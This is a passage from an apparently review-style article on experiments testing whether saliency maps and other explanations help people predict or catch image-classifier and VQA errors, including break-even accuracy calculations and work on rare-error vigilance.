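If saliency maps expose senseless features, they should help most with errors where the model attends to something strange. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, using photographs that people find easy but a classifier confidently mislabels. The photographs are "natural" because nobody manipulated them to cause the mistake. For example, ResNet-50 mistook an accordion for a vacuum cleaner in an ordinary error, and for a breastplate in the natural adversarial counterpart.

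The experiment had 160 participants in four groups of 40, who saw no explanation, only saliency maps, only examples, or both maps and examples. Each participant predicted which of two labels the model would choose for 89 photographs: about 30 that the model had labelled correctly, 30 ordinary errors and 30 natural adversarial errors. Bayesian Teaching again supplied the examples and maps.

Folke and colleagues publish regression coefficients, which the table converts into the probability that an average participant would forecast the model correctly for an average category. For example, the coefficient for adversarial errors without an explanation is −1.06, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.06), or about 26%. Showing maps adds 1.01, which brings the total to −0.05 and the probability to 49%.

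| Explanation | Model right | Ordinary error | Natural adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Maps and examples | 88% | 39% | 47% |

On these figures, maps raised overall forecast accuracy from about 50% to about 63%, a larger gain than Yang and colleagues found with the full explanation. But people with maps still predicted that the model would be right in more than half of the cases it got wrong. Adding examples to the maps made forecasts slightly less accurate when the model was wrong and clearly less accurate when it was right. The paper describes the gain from maps on adversarial errors as about four times the gain from examples, but according to its coefficients, the gain is only a little more than twice as large.

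The small loss on correct predictions is partly a ceiling effect. Without explanations, people almost never doubted the model when it was right, so even a large proportional increase in doubt changed few forecasts. Maps halved the odds that people would expect the model to give the true label, both when it was right and when it made ordinary errors. For adversarial errors, maps cut those odds by almost two thirds, a statistically significant difference from ordinary errors. This difference is better evidence that a map can point to a particular mistake, although it comes from about 30 photographs of each kind. Folke and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to attend to strange features in adversarial images, where a map can reveal them.

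### Deciding whether to believe a prediction

In both experiments, people had to predict an output they hadn't seen, but users of real systems usually see the output and have to decide whether to believe it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested that decision with two kinds of saliency map and about 950 participants across 19 small studies. One kind was Grad-CAM, and the other came from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image and chooses the label with the highest total. BagNet's maps therefore show the evidence it uses to choose the label.

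In one task, people saw a prediction with its map and said how confident they were that it was correct. In another, they saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different label, and had to choose the map for the true label. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers hid the names of the labels in both tasks so that people had to judge by the maps. The photographs showed either birds, whose species are hard for non-experts to identify, or the more varied objects in ImageNet.

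| Photographs and maps | Believed the prediction, model right | Believed the prediction, model wrong | Chose the true label's map, model right | Chose the true label's map, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

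People believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every study. With BagNet maps of ImageNet photographs, they believed right and wrong predictions almost equally often. When asked to choose among four maps, people picked the true label's map well above chance if the model was right, especially with Grad-CAM maps of birds, but did little better than guessing if it was wrong. Maps are of little use for catching errors if people can use them to identify the true label only when the model is right.

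Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage trust even in wrong predictions. But every participant saw explanations, so the results can't establish this. People may tend to say that a computer is right even when they see no explanation. The researchers left out a group without explanations because the names of the labels were hidden, so that group would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

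The study also tested two methods that compare parts of a photograph with patches from earlier images. People believed 54% and 63% of these methods' wrong predictions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE presents such explanations differently from how the models use them. That objection doesn't affect the results for saliency maps.

### Guessing what the model mistook an object for

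The clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment that used only incorrect predictions. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers a photograph and its correct label, and told them that an algorithm had mistaken it for something else. The workers had to pick the algorithm's answer from five options, four of which were random labels from the 1,000 in ImageNet.

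Workers in the map condition saw five maps of each photograph at once. Three came from a method that searches for a part of the image, limited to 20%, 40% or 50% of the pixels, that is enough to preserve the model's output. The fourth came from Grad-CAM and the fifth from SmoothGrad, which averages pixel-level maps over many slightly altered copies of the image.

In the first experiment, people correctly guessed the model's incorrect label 81% of the time without maps and 73% with them. But the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. Shen and Huang therefore ran a second experiment with the same 200 new photographs in both conditions and separate groups of workers. Accuracy again fell, from 73% without maps to 63% with them, so the drop was not due to how they had divided the photographs.

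The researchers also sorted the errors by their probable cause. The table leaves out a few photographs whose official label seemed to be wrong.

| Probable cause of the error | Photographs in the second experiment | First experiment, without and with maps | Second experiment, without and with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object looks like something else | 112 | 87%, 71% | 84%, 66% |
| The model relied on the background or scene | 18 | 75%, 54% | 59%, 41% |
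| The model looked at only part of the object | 44 | 76%, 77% | 52%, 57% |
| The model chose another object in the photograph | 20 | 77%, 83% | 71%, 74% |

Maps significantly lowered scores for the first two kinds of error in both experiments. Scores for the other two kinds rose slightly, but not significantly. The lower scores on background errors matter most to people who want to find spurious features. In the paper's example, the model answered "shower curtain" for a photograph of a bathroom without a curtain. People who saw maps found such answers harder to guess, even though maps should be especially useful there because they can show that the model relied on the room. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because only 18 photographs in the second experiment were of this kind and the researchers inferred the causes of the errors by looking at the photographs.

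Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may represent the model poorly, particularly when it has made an error, or that highlighting regions may be a poor way to communicate with people. They add that the five maps on one page may have interfered with each other. The choice of options may also have contributed. The other options were random labels of the kind found in ImageNet, so the model's answer was often the only one related to the photograph. People could do well by asking what the object resembled, or what belongs in a bathroom, without knowing anything about the model. The maps may have distracted them from that strategy.

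This result is compatible with the gains that Yang and colleagues and Folke and colleagues found. Participants in those studies didn't know when the model was wrong, and the maps made them more willing to consider that it was. Shen and Huang had already told their participants that the model was wrong, so extra doubt could not help. These participants only had to work out what the model had mistaken the image for, and the maps made them worse at it.

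### Whether right and wrong predictions have similar maps

The results may be poor because the map for a wrong label looks much like the map for the right one. BagNet provides the most direct evidence. It chooses the label with the most evidence, so people can in principle identify its answer by picking the reddest of four maps. Kim and colleagues asked people to do this for photographs of birds. Participants identified the model's answer 50.4% of the time when it was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers conclude that maps for the model's leading labels look similar to the human eye.

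The Grad-CAM maps of birds were easier to tell apart. People identified the model's answer 69.2% of the time when it was right and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. But in the wrong cases, when asked for the true species, they were correct only 26.4% of the time. The maps gave people some idea of which label the model chose, but not of whether that label was correct. This may be because the model uses features of the bird in either case. A highlighted wing is a sensible reason for naming a species, and a non-expert can't tell that the species is wrong.

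If this account is right, maps should help more when a wrong prediction rests on something visibly odd. The stronger effect on adversarial errors supports this, and a theory based on the similarity of explanations extends the idea. But people also have to recognise what is odd. Kim and colleagues repeated the ImageNet tasks while showing the true label of each photograph, which should have made a misplaced highlight easier to spot. Scores changed little, and most fell slightly. One explanation they consider is that people who know the label prefer maps that neatly cover the object, whether or not the model used the object.

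Similarity between maps is a weaker explanation for why people did worse with maps in Shen and Huang's experiment. If a map highlights a dog's face both when the model names the right breed and when it names another, it gives no clue to the error, and people should do about as well as they would without it. Similarity also doesn't easily explain background errors, because a map that highlights the bathroom should look quite different from one that highlights the object the label names. The workers may have misunderstood the maps, or the maps may have missed the background features that led to the error. It is unclear which happened, because the researchers didn't test which parts of each photograph caused the model's answer.

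### Newer studies of decisions made with a model's help

More recent experiments often measure whether people make the right decision themselves rather than whether they can predict what the model will do. Their results still show how explanations affect people when a model is right and when it is wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) studied a medical task in which people check whether software has correctly aligned a two-dimensional image with a three-dimensional one. Participants judged a balanced selection of cases that included various AI errors, and the researchers weighted the results to match how often the AI makes such errors in practice.

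After this weighting, people were right in 54.7% of cases on their own, about 71% with the AI's judgment, and 68.1% with its judgment and an explanation. Explanations helped modestly with some kinds of error, but accuracy was slightly lower overall. Participants still rated the version with explanations higher for trust and helpfulness. The study shows how a sample with a high share of errors can make explanations look more useful than they would be in ordinary work.

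Explanations can also make people follow wrong advice more closely. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues had 218 people rate six job applicants with the help of an AI system that underrated three of them. Explanations made little difference when the system's rating was accurate, but when it was too low, people who saw an explanation stayed closer to it. Maps had the opposite effect in the forecasting experiments, where they caused doubt. The kind of explanation may account for the difference, since this task involved CVs instead of photographs. Another possible reason is that participants could already see the system's answer, so an explanation could serve as an argument for it.

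*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed people an AI's prediction first and an explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, the share of correct decisions was 33.67% both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, the share fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The researchers found no evidence that the effect of explanations depended on whether the AI was right, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

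### Changing the accuracy of the whole model

To learn how people respond to a better or worse model, researchers have to vary the accuracy of the whole model, because comparing one model's correct and incorrect predictions doesn't show this. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) did so in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts features that people can name and then uses them to choose a label. A model for identifying birds, for example, might predict wing colour and beak shape before naming the species. Users can see the predicted features and, in some versions, edit them to see how the label changes.

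In their larger study, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a model that read pictures of the cards. One version gave the best advice in 98.9% of test cases and the other in 81.3%. The researchers had trained the worse version on a deck whose aces and sevens had a different design from those in the game. Its failures therefore came from a known change in the images, although participants were asked to choose a good move rather than find the cause.

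People who saw the model's concepts chose the best move more often than people who saw only its advice. The rates were 91.0% and 84.6% with the accurate model, and 81.4% and 78.1% with the inaccurate one. The concepts appeared to help more when the model was better, but Furby and colleagues report a significant benefit only for the two models taken together.

The effect of adding saliency maps is harder to establish. Everyone who saw maps could also change the concepts, and the paper reports separate scores for people who did and people who didn't.

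| Model and explanation | Didn't change any concepts | Changed concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, concepts only | 86.6% | 83.8% |
| Accurate model, concepts and maps | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Inaccurate model, concepts only | 75.7% | 84.3% |
| Inaccurate model, concepts and maps | 83.5% | 86.6% |

People with maps did slightly worse or about the same with the accurate model, and better with the inaccurate one. We would expect this pattern if maps mainly help people resist bad advice. But each row represents only about 13 people, and participants chose whether to change concepts, so the two columns may contain different kinds of players.

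In a smaller study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless growth. All saw the model's concepts and could change them, and one group also saw saliency maps. The doctors were right 75% of the time without maps and 81.7% with them. If the groups were equal in size, that is a difference of four diagnoses in 60. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), even in a one-tailed test, which checks only for an improvement. The model was right on seven of the ten photographs and had the same accuracy for everyone, so the study does not compare a better model with a worse one.

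*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) also found that the value of concept models depends on whether the model is right. People's success depended more on the model's correctness under three kinds of AI support than in the comparison condition. The odds of a correct answer when the model was right, divided by the odds when it was wrong, gave a ratio 3.3 to 6.2 times as large as in the comparison condition. People thus gained from the model's correct predictions but were also more exposed to its mistakes.

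People's beliefs about a model's accuracy may matter as well as its real accuracy. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) described an AI system to some people as highly accurate and to others as less accurate. Participants made decisions about business processes. Explanations improved decisions more in the group that expected low accuracy, and the researchers suggest that these people examined the explanations more critically. The study varied only the description of the system, so it doesn't show how people respond to a model that really makes more mistakes.

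*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) varied the number of mistakes that people saw. Sixty students reviewed 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier, which was right either 70% or 95% of the time. A third of the students saw no explanation, a third saw highlights on telling features such as eyes, ears and paws, and a third saw highlights on the background or on nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew all the highlights by hand.

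The students then saw 50 new photographs without highlights, predicted whether the classifier would be right about each one, and finally estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen the uninformative highlights expected more mistakes than students in either of the other groups. Their final accuracy estimates were significantly lower only than those of students who had seen no highlights. Nourani and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on whether the classifier was right 70% or 95% of the time. Students who had seen sensible highlights didn't give higher estimates than those who had seen none.

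So the students were judging the classifier partly by its apparent reasons, even though they had just seen how often it was right. Nourani and colleagues treat the lower estimates as errors, which they were for photographs like those in the experiment. But a real classifier that identifies dogs by the grass behind them might do well on one collection of photographs and fail on dogs indoors. The students' doubts would be reasonable for someone deciding whether to use such a classifier on other photographs.

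## Why the model's accuracy changes what an explanation is worth

The students in Nourani and colleagues' experiment could recognise the uninformative highlights only by comparing them with their own idea of where highlights should be. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) presents a theory based on that comparison, which predicts how much a given saliency map will change people's forecasts of a model's predictions. The theory also helps explain why maps have made people better at forecasting a model's errors but worse at forecasting its correct predictions. Maps can therefore help people forecast the predictions of a poor model and hinder them with a good one.

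### Comparing the map with one's own

The theory starts by assuming that people who see no explanation rely on belief projection. People who see a saliency map compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label. If the map looks more like their map for "flagpole" than their map for "barn", they shift towards expecting "flagpole".

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, combines the initial expectation with the comparison:

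P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) ÷ Σ [p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)]

Here x is the photograph, c is a label and e is the saliency map. Before people see the map, they give probability P(c | x) to the model choosing label c, and after seeing it they give probability P(c | e, x). The term p(e | c, x) measures how well people think the map fits label c. The sum runs over all the available labels, c′, so that the final probabilities add up to one.

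To calculate the fit, the theory needs the map that people would draw for label c. Call it d, and let eᵢ and dᵢ be the values of the two maps at pixel i. Their similarity is

s = Σ eᵢdᵢ ÷ (√Σeᵢ² × √Σdᵢ²)

This equals 1 if both maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no highlighted pixel in common. The fit is then

p(e | c, x) = λ × exp(−λ(1 − s))

where λ is a positive number that sets how quickly the fit falls as the maps become less alike. It is the only number the researchers had to estimate from people's forecasts. The exponential shape comes from a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987. People extend what they know about one thing to another less and less as the two become more different, and the decline is steep at first and then levels off.

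Suppose people see a photograph of a barn with a weathervane, and give a probability of 80% to "barn" and 20% to "flagpole". The picture has five patches: the weathervane, the roof and three patches of wall. The saliency map is 1 on the weathervane, 0.75 on the roof and 0 on the walls. People would highlight only the weathervane for "flagpole", which gives a similarity of 0.8, and the roof and walls equally for "barn", which gives 0.3. If λ is 4, the fit is 1.80 for "flagpole" and 0.24 for "barn". (The fit can exceed 1 because it is not a probability, and only the ratio of the two fits matters.) The new probability of "flagpole" is 0.2 × 1.80 ÷ (0.2 × 1.80 + 0.8 × 0.24), or 65%. If the two similarities had been equal, it would have stayed at 20%.

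*The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested Shepard's law with 605,019 judgments about photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. When people rated how alike two pictures were, an exponential curve explained 58% to 85% of the variation, compared with 44% to 78% for a straight line. When people judged whether a property of one animal or plant would also hold for another, the curve explained 20% to 52%, only about two percentage points more than the line. The results support the exponential shape, but people compared photographs instead of saliency maps, and the distances between pictures came from their own judgments, whereas the theory calculates similarity from pixels.

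*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of highlighted words in text, suggests that people compare the highlighted words with those they would have chosen, and think well of the explanation when they match. The researchers noticed the same habit in themselves when they looked over automatically generated highlights before the study. Participants rated highlights made by people above those from an automatic method, but only when the answers were correct.

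### How well the theory predicted people's forecasts

Yang, Folke and Shafto registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They reused the forecasting task and 89 photographs from Folke and colleagues, 30 of which the model had labelled correctly. One group of 41 people made forecasts without maps, and another group of 46 made them with maps. Separate groups drew the maps that the theory requires, 65 people for the true labels and 72 for the alternatives. The researchers used the forecasts made without maps as the initial probabilities.

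| | Correct forecasts, model right | Correct forecasts, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 86% | 33% |
| With map, measured | 83% | 47% |
| With map, predicted by the theory | 84% | 45% |

People without saliency maps expected the model to be right on 73% of the photographs, but it was right on only 34%. The theory reproduces the effect of the maps both when the model was right and when it was wrong, even though its formulas don't use that information.

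In this experiment, maps cut the odds that people expected the true label by an average of about 44% when the model was wrong and about 21% when it was right. This is stronger evidence than the barn-and-flagpole experiment gave that people learned from the maps and didn't just become more doubtful in general. In that experiment, doubt grew at least as much for correct predictions as for wrong ones. But the 21% figure here rests on only 30 photographs.

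Across individual photographs, the theory's predictions and people's forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that both ranked the photographs in the same order. Much of this correlation could come from the initial probabilities, which the researchers had measured and built into the predictions. They therefore compared the theory with three rival models, each time fitting the models to 88 photographs and predicting the remaining one.

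| Rival model | Squared error above the theory's |
|---|---|
| Ignores the map and keeps the initial probabilities | 0.014 |
| Compares maps by adding up the differences at each pixel | 0.005 |
| Replaces the exponential with a curve that doesn't fall steadily as maps become less alike | 0.015 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Maps changed forecast accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points per photograph, with a standard deviation of 17. A prediction that ignored the maps would therefore typically be off by about 19 points. The theory reduces this error to about 15 points, which is a reduction of about 40% in squared error. Some of the remaining error is chance, since each group had fewer than 50 people. The model that adds up pixel differences achieves most of the same improvement, so the test supports the general idea of comparing maps more strongly than it supports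 this particular measure of similarity.

The drawings are a weak point. For the true label, the researchers asked people to enclose the object, but for the alternative, they asked people to enclose the regions they believed the robot had attended to. The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew maps for the true labels, because their drawings differed too much from the average. The preregistered exclusion rule was even stricter and led to the same conclusions.

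People may also reason in more than one way. *CoAX* (2026) models several strategies that people might use to predict an AI's decisions from tables of data. These models matched people's decisions better than standard machine-learning substitutes did.

### Wrong answers with sensible-looking maps

The theory predicts what people will infer from a map, but that inference may be false. Suppose the classifier again labels the barn "flagpole", but the map now covers the roof and walls, giving a similarity of 0.8 for "barn" and 0.3 for "flagpole". People lower the probability they give to "flagpole" from 20% to 3%, so the map makes them more confident in the wrong forecast. In the experiment, maps lowered forecast accuracy for 33 of the 89 photographs. The theory can predict such failures, but viewers can't use it to avoid them, because nothing in the map looks wrong. A map also can't help much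 if people would draw nearly the same one for both labels, as they might for two breeds of terrier.

On some medical images, a model's wrong answers often come with saliency maps that look sensible. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers to flag findings such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both classifiers on X-rays from that hospital and from Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the classifier and site. For each flag, they measured how strongly the saliency map was concentrated on the chest.

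With the convolutional network, the typical Grad-CAM map was about 1.6 times as concentrated on the chest as an evenly spread map would be, whether the flag was right or wrong. At the training hospital, 63.6% of its flags were wrong, as were 64.8% of the half with the most concentrated maps. In Hanoi, keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps would have lowered the share of wrong flags from 56.6% to 50.3%, but selecting by the network's confidence would have lowered it to 42.1%.

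No doctors looked at the maps in this study. A radiologist might notice that a map highlights the wrong part of a lung, which this measure would miss. But someone who checks only that the map highlights the chest would learn almost nothing about whether to trust the classifier's prediction.

### Break-even accuracy

If maps improve forecasts of errors but worsen forecasts of correct predictions, their overall effect depends on how common each kind of case is. Let a be the model's accuracy. Since forecast accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, an explanation changes it as follows:

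change in forecast accuracy = a × change in sensitivity + (1 − a) × change in specificity

The break-even accuracy is the value of a at which this change is zero. If specificity rises by G points and sensitivity falls by L points, the gain and the loss cancel when a × L = (1 − a) × G, so the break-even accuracy is G ÷ (G + L). When the model's accuracy is above this value, the explanation lowers forecast accuracy.

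The papers don't include this calculation, but their published figures are enough to do it. In the barn-and-flagpole experiment by Yang and colleagues, maps and helpful examples raised specificity by 11.4 points and lowered sensitivity by 6.4, so the break-even accuracy is 11.4 ÷ 17.8, or about 64%. For ordinary errors in the experiment by Folke and colleagues, the coefficients imply a gain of 16.3 points and a loss of 2.6, which puts the break-even accuracy at about 86%.

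The table applies both results to models of different accuracy, assuming that the gains and losses stay the same.

| Model accuracy | Change in forecast accuracy, Yang and colleagues | Change in forecast accuracy, Folke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | +5.5 points | +10.0 points |
| 50% | +2.5 points | +6.8 points |
| 76% | −2.1 points | +1.9 points |
| 90% | −4.6 points | −0.7 points |
| 95% | −5.5 points | −1.7 points |

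In both experiments, the model mislabeled about two thirds of the photographs, as in the first row, so both found a clear overall benefit. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same changes in people's judgment would produce an overall loss. Including many errors was reasonable because researchers need them to measure specificity well, but readers can't assume that the overall benefit would carry over to a model in ordinary use.

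The break-even figures are uncertain. The results of Yang, Folke and Shafto give a third estimate, 14 ÷ (14 + 3), or about 82%. But the published standard errors imply that the 3-point loss has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true effect on correct predictions could be anything from an 11-point loss to a small gain. An 11-point loss would lower the break-even accuracy to 56%, while a gain would mean that maps help at any accuracy.

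The two main estimates also describe different explanations. The 64% estimate is for maps combined with examples. For maps alone, the rough conversion in the previous section would give about 54%. The 86% estimate is for an average participant and an average category, where forecasts of correct predictions were already close to 100% and had little room to change. For the natural adversarial errors in the same experiment, the break-even accuracy would be about 90%.

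A different task can reverse the trade-off. Müller found that saliency maps led people to infer that an AI was correct, and so to agree with wrong predictions. If maps make people more trusting, sensitivity rises and specificity falls, so the explanation helps only with models *above* the break-even accuracy. Maps may have this effect when people can already see the model's answer. The table therefore applies only to tasks in which maps make people more doubtful.

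### When catching an error matters more

Forecast accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a false alarm (expecting an error when the model is right) may take a few minutes to check, while a missed error could be dangerous. If catching one more error is worth w times as much as avoiding one false alarm, the explanation is worthwhile when w is greater than (a × L) ÷ ((1 − a) × G).

If a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, then on Folke and colleagues' figures, saliency maps would help people catch about 8 more of the 50 errors but also lead them to raise about 25 more false alarms. For the maps to do more good than harm, catching an error would have to be worth at least about three times as much as avoiding a false alarm, or about eleven times as much on Yang and colleagues' figures. With a model that is right 99% of the time, these ratios rise to about 16 and 55.

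A ratio of three would be easy to justify in cancer screening but harder to justify for software that sorts holiday photographs. The calculation also assumes that people act on their forecasts, which neither experiment tested. Participants chose between two labels before seeing the model's answer, so correctly forecasting an error is only a proxy for catching one at work.

### How accurate classifiers are

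The best ImageNet classifiers passed 90% accuracy in 2021, which is above all three main break-even estimates. Older models are closer to break-even. Folke and colleagues report 75.9% for their version of ResNet-50, close to the original network's accuracy, and at that level the two experiments give different answers about whether maps would help. Yang and colleagues used a modified version that scored only 52.9% on the full set of labels, low enough that maps would help by either estimate.

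A model's accuracy also depends on which of its decisions people review. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, only 36% of the convolutional network's flags at the training hospital were right. But the network left most possible findings unflagged, and nearly all of those decisions were right. Its accuracy across all decisions was about 92%, calculated from the paper's figures. The model is therefore far below the break-even accuracy for a radiologist who reviews only the flags, but above it for one who also checks the unflagged findings.

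However, low accuracy alone doesn't make saliency maps useful. Under the formula, maps would be worth using to review the flags only if they helped people recognise the wrong ones, but in that study the maps for right and wrong flags were about equally concentrated on the chest.

### When errors are rare

The table is based on the assumption that an explanation changes sensitivity and specificity by the same amounts whatever the model's accuracy. That may not be true once people learn how often the model fails. Participants in the barn-and-flagpole experiment could not learn this, but someone who works with a good model for weeks will expect correct answers.

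Research on visual search suggests that people also become worse at noticing errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that specialists, too, missed cancers when 1% of cases had cancer but found the same ones when 50% did.

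Telling people the rate may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though the researchers had announced the proportion before each block of images. Feedback may help more. In a second experiment, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. People missed fewer of these when half of the practice images with feedback were cancerous than when 20% were.

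Part of the effect is that people change how much evidence they demand. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people report fewer targets when targets are rare, which lowers both correct detections and false alarms. If people treat a model's errors the same way, specificity will fall and sensitivity will rise when errors are rare, with or without saliency maps.

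As a rough calculation, suppose that experience with a good model triples the odds that people expect it to be right on any given photograph, and that maps still change those odds by the same proportion. The break-even accuracy would then rise from 64% to about 72% on Yang and colleagues' figures, and from 86% to about 91% on Folke and colleagues'. For a model that is right 95% of the time, maps would still lower forecast accuracy, but by 2.3 points instead of 5.5 on the first set of figures and by 0.4 instead of 1.7 on the second. When people trust the model more, the maps cause fewer false alarms but also help them catch fewer errors.

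The most direct test of whether people miss more of a model's errors when those errors are rare gave mixed results. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) had people search for a letter T among similar shapes while a simulated model drew a box around what it had supposedly found. The model's accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% across six groups. Sometimes it boxed another shape in a picture without a T, an error people could catch just by looking inside the box. People almost always caught these errors when the model was often wrong, but significantly less often when it was right 95% of the time. However, each person in the 95% group saw only two such errors, and later experiments with 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy didn't show that people consistently caught fewer as accuracy rose. In some comparisons, they caught more with the more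 accurate model.

People's beliefs about the model's accuracy may matter as well as its actual accuracy. Among participants whose model was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. Overestimating the model may have made people careless, or they may have overestimated it because they overlooked its errors.

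Recent failures could also affect how closely people check a model's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, found that participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern is real, people using a highly accurate model would rarely see the failures that make them look closely. None of these experiments on rare targets and errors used saliency maps, so it is unknown whether a map would keep people alert or whether they would stop looking at it too.

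## Visual question answering: predicting whether the system will be right

A VQA system can go wrong in more ways than an image classifier because it has to interpret a question as well as an image. It may attend to the right object but misidentify it, or base its answer on the question's wording and hardly use the image. Four experiments have tested whether explanations help people predict these errors. In each, people saw an image and a question, sometimes with an explanation, and predicted whether the system's answer would be correct before they saw it.

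Studies disagree on whether explanations help. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no benefit, while *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) reported a large one. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) found a significant benefit only when the system was wrong. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021), attention maps did not help on their own, but people did slightly better when they also saw "error maps", which mark the areas the system is likely to misread.

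| Study | System | Explanations | Feedback | Sample | Share of answers that were right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Attention model from 2016, 1,000 possible answers | Attention maps, Grad-CAM maps or confidence charts | During practice, for some groups | 280 people | 58% | No significant effect |
| Park and colleagues | Attention model, 3,000 possible answers | Attention map with a written justification | None reported | Not reported | 50% | Forecast accuracy of 57.5% without, 70.0% with |
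| Alipour and colleagues | Attention model from 2017, 3,000 possible answers | Attention maps, labelled objects, text and combinations | After every prediction | 90 people, 10,513 predictions | Not reported | Significant gain only when the system was wrong |
| Ray and colleagues | Transformer, 3,129 possible answers | Attention maps, with or without error maps | None reported | 12,510 predictions | 47% to 54% | 57.2% without, 56.9% with attention maps, about 60% with error maps added |

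The shares for Ray and colleagues are calculated from their published scores. Where the share is known, the system was right about half the time, so these experiments provide little evidence about how well people would predict the success of a system that is right 90% of the time.

### Feedback helped but maps did not

Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave each participant one question to consider for 100 images. They used seven questions, including "Is it raining?", "What room is this?" and "What color is the umbrella?" The first 50 images were for practice and the other 50 were for the test. During practice, some participants learned after each prediction whether the system had been right.

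Among people who saw no explanations, feedback raised forecast accuracy by 13.09 points, from 62.66% to about 76%. Explanations made no significant difference to people who had feedback, whether the explanations appeared throughout or only during practice. They also made no significant difference to people who had no feedback and saw explanations only during the test.

This contrast probably arises because feedback reveals patterns in the system's answers. The system often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image showed. When asked for the colour of a small object, it might name the main colour of the whole scene. People can notice these patterns after a few dozen images, but a saliency map of one rainy street can't show that the system would have answered "no" to almost any picture.

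Feedback also helped people predict the system's exact answer, but explanations again made no significant difference. People were right 21.27% of the time without feedback and 51.11% with it. Always choosing the system's most common answer to each question would have scored 31.43%, so people with feedback had learned more than those answers. From feedback on "What time is it?", for example, they learned that the system usually named a part of the day instead of a clock time. They also learned which kinds of picture went with which answer.

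The experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit from maps. The researchers divided the 280 participants between two tasks and at least five combinations of feedback and explanation, so the groups averaged 28 people at most. With groups that small and 50 test images each, chance could easily produce a difference of three points in either direction. A benefit of ten points or more would probably have been visible.

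The researchers also trained simple neural networks to predict the system's success, which gives some idea of how much information the maps contained.

| Information given to the predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The system's scores for its five leading answers | 61.43% |
| Question and general image features | 65% |
| Question and Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
| The system's scores for all 1,000 answers | 81% |

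The Grad-CAM predictor did about eight points better than the one with general image features. This suggests that the maps contain information about whether the system will succeed, and that people didn't manage to use it. Even a trained network could do little with the scores for the five leading answers, which may explain why the confidence charts didn't help people either.

But the comparison between people and the Grad-CAM predictor is only rough. The predictor learned from two thirds of the dataset's validation questions, while each participant had at most 50 practice images. A network can also pick up faint regularities in a grid of numbers that a person would miss in a coloured blob. The researchers don't report a predictor that used only the question, so it is unclear how much of the 73.14% came from the maps. They say they included the automatic scores only for perspective, and they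 draw no conclusions about whether people or machines are better at the task. People who saw no maps but had practised with feedback on one question scored slightly higher than this predictor.

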